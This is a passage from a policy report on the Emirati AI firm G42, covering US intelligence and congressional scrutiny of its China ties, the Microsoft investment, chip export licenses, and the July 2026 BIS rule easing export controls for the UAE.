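Estevez toured G42's headquarters, met Tahnoon's chief of staff and came away satisfied, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Other US officials were less sure, and the White House turned to the CIA, which sent an officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi. Gannon met Xiao repeatedly, and Xiao assured him that Americans could have access to G42's data centers and employees.

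Nasha Niva reports that when US intelligence found facts that contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon quietly told Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared. This is probably the best evidence on whether G42 kept its word, and it suggests that the company's assurances were not fully accurate at first but that it corrected problems once the Americans pointed them out. Some officials in Washington still did not trust the Emiratis. Somebody could also have hidden the problems better after the warnings, and the summary does not explain how the CIA ruled this out.

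Chinese state media interpreted the same investigation differently. *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026), an article in the Global Times (环球时报), said that American intelligence could not establish anything beyond normal business between G42 and China. It acknowledged that G42 had replaced a batch of Chinese equipment with products from the American company Cisco.

Published figures for the equipment G42 got rid of do not match. Nasha Niva's summary puts the Huawei equipment at $150 million, less than a tenth of the figure G42's representative gave CSIS. The larger figure covers all Chinese hardware and may reflect the original purchase price, which could explain some of the gap. An audit might settle the question. Tahnoon had agreed to one in June 2023, and NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* also says he accepted outside compliance checks. Neither outlet says who carried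 out the checks or what they found.

Congress had less access than the executive branch. Select Committee staff planned to meet G42 and Emirati officials during a trip to the region on July 16–19, 2024, a week after the news about Lunate, according to The Media Line's *UAE Ambassador Obstructs Meetings Between Emirati AI Firm and US Congressional Staffers*. An unnamed congressional spokesperson told Reuters that Ambassador Al Otaiba had "personally intervened" to stop the meetings, Alper reported. The committee therefore could not question G42 on that visit.

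Later evidence does not settle whether G42 kept its promises. The missile allegation that became public in October 2025 concerns events in 2022, so it cannot show that G42 broke promises it made afterward. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment, told a congressional hearing that officials had looked into G42 thoroughly and that, as far as he knew, it had cut its ties with China. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that he also said G42 had agreed to a system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using its computing clusters in the UAE in breach of export rules. That system would help detect misuse of new chips, but it would not show what happened to the old equipment or the Chinese shares.

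G42's promises also did not bind other Emirati companies. The state-owned telecommunications company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024, the month G42 announced its divestment. The agreement covered work on e&'s infrastructure, including data centers. CSIS noted that e& also owned 40 percent of Khazna, the G42 company building data centers for Microsoft. One senior Emirati official said that decoupling from China was necessary in an "isolated part of our economy," and another called a complete break "anathema."

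### What the letter can have caused

The letter came too late to have caused the 2023 understanding or Xiao's promise to stop buying from Huawei. The Times article of November 27 is more likely to have influenced Xiao's timing, since he spoke to the Financial Times the following week.

The February announcement is the only step the letter could have hastened. It came a month after the committee published the letter and about a week after Gallagher's February 2 deadline for Commerce. But if G42's representative gave CSIS the right date, the company had already divested in November, so the letter could only have influenced its decision to announce the divestment. In December, Confino still described G42 as a ByteDance shareholder, though he may have relied on older reporting.

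In early 2024, Clemmensen, Redlich and Rumley gave Congress some of the credit for the divestment, which they called an "apparent acknowledgment" of American concerns. They argued that pressure from Congress and the executive branch together, "whether coordinated or not," had been effective. This is plausible, since officials had raised possible penalties in private and Gallagher named one in public, which could have made it harder for G42 to delay. But they inferred this from the order of events and did not mention the understanding with BIS.

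G42 also had strong commercial reasons to leave China. It wanted Nvidia chips. The Microsoft investment followed about a year of talks, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in UAE's G42, Will Get Board Seat* (2024), so the talks began well before the letter. Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS that America's technological lead was the key reason they were willing to decouple from China in AI. The letter most likely affected when and how publicly G42 described a withdrawal it had already agreed to make.

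## What the US government decided, from the Microsoft deal to the 2026 chip rule

Commerce does not appear to have answered Gallagher's letter publicly, either by his deadline of February 2, 2024 or later, though it may have replied privately. He had asked for an explanation only if Commerce decided not to list G42, so it could stay silent until it made that decision. When two House chairmen returned to the subject that July, they mentioned the letter but not a reply.

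It is also unclear whether Commerce ever formally considered a listing. Senate Banking Democrats wrote in 2026 that G42 had been "under evaluation" for the Entity List. But the phrase they quote about the list also appears word for word in the January 2024 press summary from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which describes what Gallagher wanted. So their claim probably comes from his request and is not evidence of a review.

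BIS did not list G42. Raimondo instead helped to arrange an American investment in the company.

### The Microsoft investment

In mid-April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. According to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and G42 would run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The two companies also planned to build digital infrastructure in countries in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa where G42 already operated. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) pointed out that Microsoft would get much of its money back as G42 paid for Azure.

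The deal came with security terms. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a first-of-its-kind Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement as the anchor of the partnership. Microsoft called the agreement with the two governments binding, and the deal gave it the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW. A New York Times report in The Straits Times said the accord included protections for the AI products Microsoft shared with G42 and an agreement to remove Chinese equipment from G42's operations. Microsoft, an American company with a seat on G42's board, could now check at least part of what G42 had promised BIS in 2023.

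Raimondo traveled to the UAE twice to discuss security arrangements for this and other partnerships, according to Deccan Herald's *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*, another reprint of the Times report. She argued that in emerging technology "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp." Smith said the US wanted the most important technology "guarded by a trusted US company."

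Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, told the Council on Foreign Relations that June that the deal was a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024). Chhabra said Washington wanted trusted digital infrastructure in countries where it had a strong military or economic presence, so it had an interest in offering them an alternative to Huawei. According to CSIS, the Biden administration assumed that foreign governments would accept a good deal of procedure to get superior American technology. It could therefore offer them computing power and attach conditions through export licenses.

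Gallagher and Raimondo both worried that American technology would reach China through G42. He wanted Commerce to consider keeping the technology from the company, while she wanted an American company to supply it under supervision. A strict listing would have made her approach very difficult, because BIS would by default have denied licenses for the equipment G42 needed to replace Huawei's. The weakness of her approach was its heavy reliance on Microsoft, which had invested $1.5 billion in G42 and had a commercial interest in the partnership going well.

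### Objections in Congress

The deal did not satisfy the lawmakers most worried about G42. In May 2024, Politico's *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024) described "growing unease" among the China hawks whom the deal seemed designed to impress. By then, Microsoft and G42 were in early talks about a further agreement that could transfer cutting-edge American technology to G42, according to The Circuit's *China hawks in Congress debate Microsoft-G42 deal* (2024).

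On July 10, Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher at the Select Committee, wrote to Sullivan at the White House. They described the deal as having two phases (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). In the first, Microsoft would restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to G42. The second would involve exporting such technology to the UAE, and the chairmen wanted "significantly more robust" safeguards before it began. They objected that the administration was moving quickly without consulting Congress or having clear regulations.

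They made two main requests:

- The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the US intelligence agencies as a whole, should assess G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party, military and state. It should also assess the risk that the partnership would pass American technology to China, including research and engineering know-how as well as hardware.
- The administration should share the results before anyone transferred technology, services or research to G42, and should brief the committees before it approved the second phase.

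The chairmen alleged that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese entities, including some "working to evade U.S. sanctions and export controls," but did not name them. They also noted that the UAE's president had recently discussed AI cooperation while in Beijing. Six months after Gallagher's letter, his committee was asking for conditions on the partnership. The chairmen did not ask for an Entity List designation, and they wrote that they supported the administration's efforts to work with companies like Microsoft.

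The House Select Committee on the CCP took a similar position in its inquiry summary the next day. It wrote that the deal "could be very positive for America" because it would benefit American business and strengthen ties with an important country. The committee also warned that the deal could open a "backdoor" for advanced technology to reach China. It wanted the government to allow the agreement only after the intelligence assessment.

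It is unclear whether the National Intelligence Council ever delivered an assessment. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to NSA on Microsoft's Billion Dollar Partnership with UAE Firm G42* (2024) describes the request as one for a classified briefing, so the public might not have heard about it even if it was delivered. Commerce did not mention an assessment when it approved chips for G42 in 2025, nor did BIS in its 2026 rule.

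### The licenses of 2024 and 2025

The first reported license after the deal was for Microsoft. Nover (2024), citing Axios, wrote in December that the government had let Microsoft export advanced AI chips to a Microsoft facility in the UAE. The administration would heavily restrict access to the site and exclude China, its officials and anyone under sanctions. Commerce had not formally announced the license, and it was unclear whose chips Microsoft would send. The arrangement fits Smith's description of a trusted American guard, because Microsoft would keep control of the chips.

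The Trump administration went further and let G42 buy chips itself, although this took most of 2025. In March the Treasury-led committee that screens foreign investment cleared G42's stake in the chipmaker Cerebras. In May Commerce rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have capped the UAE's chip imports, and the two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. A preliminary plan would have let the UAE buy 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to Senate Banking Democrats.

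But the October 2023 license requirement was still in force, and G42 did not get its chips right away. In October 2025 the administration reportedly left G42 out of a deal to export Nvidia chips to a small group of companies. A spokesperson responded that G42 had the protocols to house and own the most advanced chips safely, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The claim about ownership was important because Microsoft could already operate such chips in the Emirates.

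Commerce approved G42's purchases on November 19, 2025, less than a month after the Financial Times published its report about Huawei and Chinese missiles. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which the department did not publish, and BIS was to monitor compliance. G42 (2025) said the decision marked a shift from planning to deployment. The company was building a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE for OpenAI.

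The approval covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the preliminary plan. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, and G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size by July 2026.

Meanwhile, G42 tried to show that it could police its own data centers. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that, after the two governments met in March 2026, the State Department acknowledged G42's progress on a "Regulated Technology Environment" that was already operating. The department linked continued access to American chips to "demonstrable security compliance." It also said that G42 and its partners were "exploring" a monitoring system. Helberg had told Congress in February that the company had agreed to build that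 system, so the department's wording suggests it was less advanced than his testimony had implied.

### What the July 2026 rule allows

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a favored country group, A:5, and removed it from D:3 and D:4, the groups for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register rule).

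BIS normally does not require a license to sell advanced chips to countries in A:5, unless the buyer or its parent is based in a place such as China. The move could therefore have let nearly every company in the UAE buy these chips without a license. BIS prevented this by keeping the requirement for the UAE and exempting only certain recipients that it vets. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* calls the result unusual because the UAE belongs to none of the four traditional international export control regimes.

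The rule also limits who may use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a license exception for certain military, space and dual-use goods.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Goods under STA | Expiry date in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No license | Eligible | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No license | Not eligible | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license | Eligible | None |
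| MGX | License, with favorable review | Not eligible | Not applicable |
| Other Emirati companies | License, unless BIS approves them | Not eligible, unless BIS approves them | Not applicable |

Core42 is a G42 company, and G42's entry on the approved list includes its cloud subsidiary. BIS set no limit on the number of chips they may receive, but the final recipient and every end user must be on the list. In August 2026, an American supplier could therefore sell G42 an H100 server for G42's data center in Abu Dhabi without a license, but would need one if G42 were buying the server for a local bank to use.

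The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS said that if the companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply again to keep their status. The Secretary of Commerce would decide on a new application within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. This group is smaller than the committee that decides on Entity List designations, where the Defense and Energy departments also vote.

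BIS did not define "U.S. company." The phrase could refer to where G42 is headquartered, where it is incorporated, or who owns it. For the American firms on the list, BIS used the clearer term "U.S.-headquartered."

The approval would not protect G42 from the Entity List. BIS noted that the approval "does not overcome" the license requirements in part 744 of the EAR, which depend on who will use an item and for what. That part includes the Entity List. If the End-User Review Committee listed G42 for all items, suppliers would again need licenses for the H100 server, even while G42 remained on the approved list. The government therefore kept the power that Gallagher had asked it to consider using.

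### The dispute over the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mostly military and economic reasons for the change. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its commitment to preventing diversion, and its support during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. The UAE had also reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. In the rule itself, BIS added that it had an export control officer in the UAE and worked closely with the authorities there. BIS did not discuss G42's Chinese partners or explain why it now trusted the company.

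Just Security published the most detailed criticism. Its contributors argued that G42 could now buy chips without the security conditions Commerce had imposed on earlier shipments. The licenses for those shipments had also limited China's ability to use data centers in the UAE remotely, but they no longer applied to new purchases. The contributors said the US would have less authority to prevent the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system. They also said the UAE had made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China.

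The rule's text largely supports the criticism about conditions. BIS did not include any security or reporting requirements specific to G42's chips, and the rule does not mention remote access, even though Gallagher had warned in 2024 that Huawei could get around export controls by using a partner's cloud. G42 may keep the protections it built for its licenses, and it has a strong reason to do so because a decision on renewal is due in 2027. But BIS would find it harder to penalize a lapse in those protections than a breach of a license condition.

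Talal Al Kaissi, who defended G42 in the Times in 2023 and is now Core42's chief executive, said the change would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). TNW reported that the UAE's foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, dismissed the argument that chip exports to the Gulf open a route to China.

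Critics also question the administration's motives. Senate Banking Democrats, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that an entity associated with Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for about $500 million four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. At least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front. Xiao and Edelman, G42's general counsel, then joined World Liberty's board. The senators wrote that the deal and later decisions favoring the UAE "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

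Helberg rejected a similar suggestion at the February 2026 hearing, before BIS issued the rule. He said the suggestion assumed that the UAE had received technology it could not otherwise have had, and that this was untrue because the US wanted to export AI chips. TNW noted that nobody had made a finding of improper conduct against any party.

The order of events does not show that the investment led to the approvals. Officials had reportedly promised G42 access to chips in 2023, so the investment cannot explain why Washington was willing to deal with the company at all. The government has published little about how it decided, so it is harder to rule out that the investment affected how much G42 received and how few conditions came with it.

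On February 12, 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate the chip approvals. In the letter, which House Oversight Democrats published, she asked whether career experts were consulted, whether any agency objected and whether BIS had a clear policy before it issued licenses. She planned to open her own investigation as a subcommittee chair once Democrats regained the majority, according to her office's *Kamlager-Dove Pursues Investigation into Corrupt Trump, UAE AI Chip Deal* (2026). Democrats won the House in November 2026, so she may be able to begin in January 2027.

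### Talks about American ownership

Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become a US company "mostly owned by U.S. investors," according to Just Security. Days after the rule took effect, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to Americans, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

G42 was holding exploratory talks with potential investors to raise billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). Bloomberg reported on September 4, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that executives had also discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new entity in the US. G42 had made no final decision, and a representative told Bloomberg that the company did not comment on confidential discussions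 or potential transactions.

A majority sale would be a much bigger change than the Microsoft deal, which left Tahnoon in control. TNW probably overstated the effect when it argued that American ownership would turn a temporary license into something like a property right. The American companies on the approved list also depend on a regulation, which BIS issued without public comment and could amend the same way.

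A new American entity might change less, because if Tahnoon controlled it, G42 could have a US address and the same owner, much like in the Lunate transfer. Whether that would satisfy BIS depends on how the agency defines a "U.S. company." G42 does not appear to have announced a sale or a new structure by early December 2026, four months before its approval expires.
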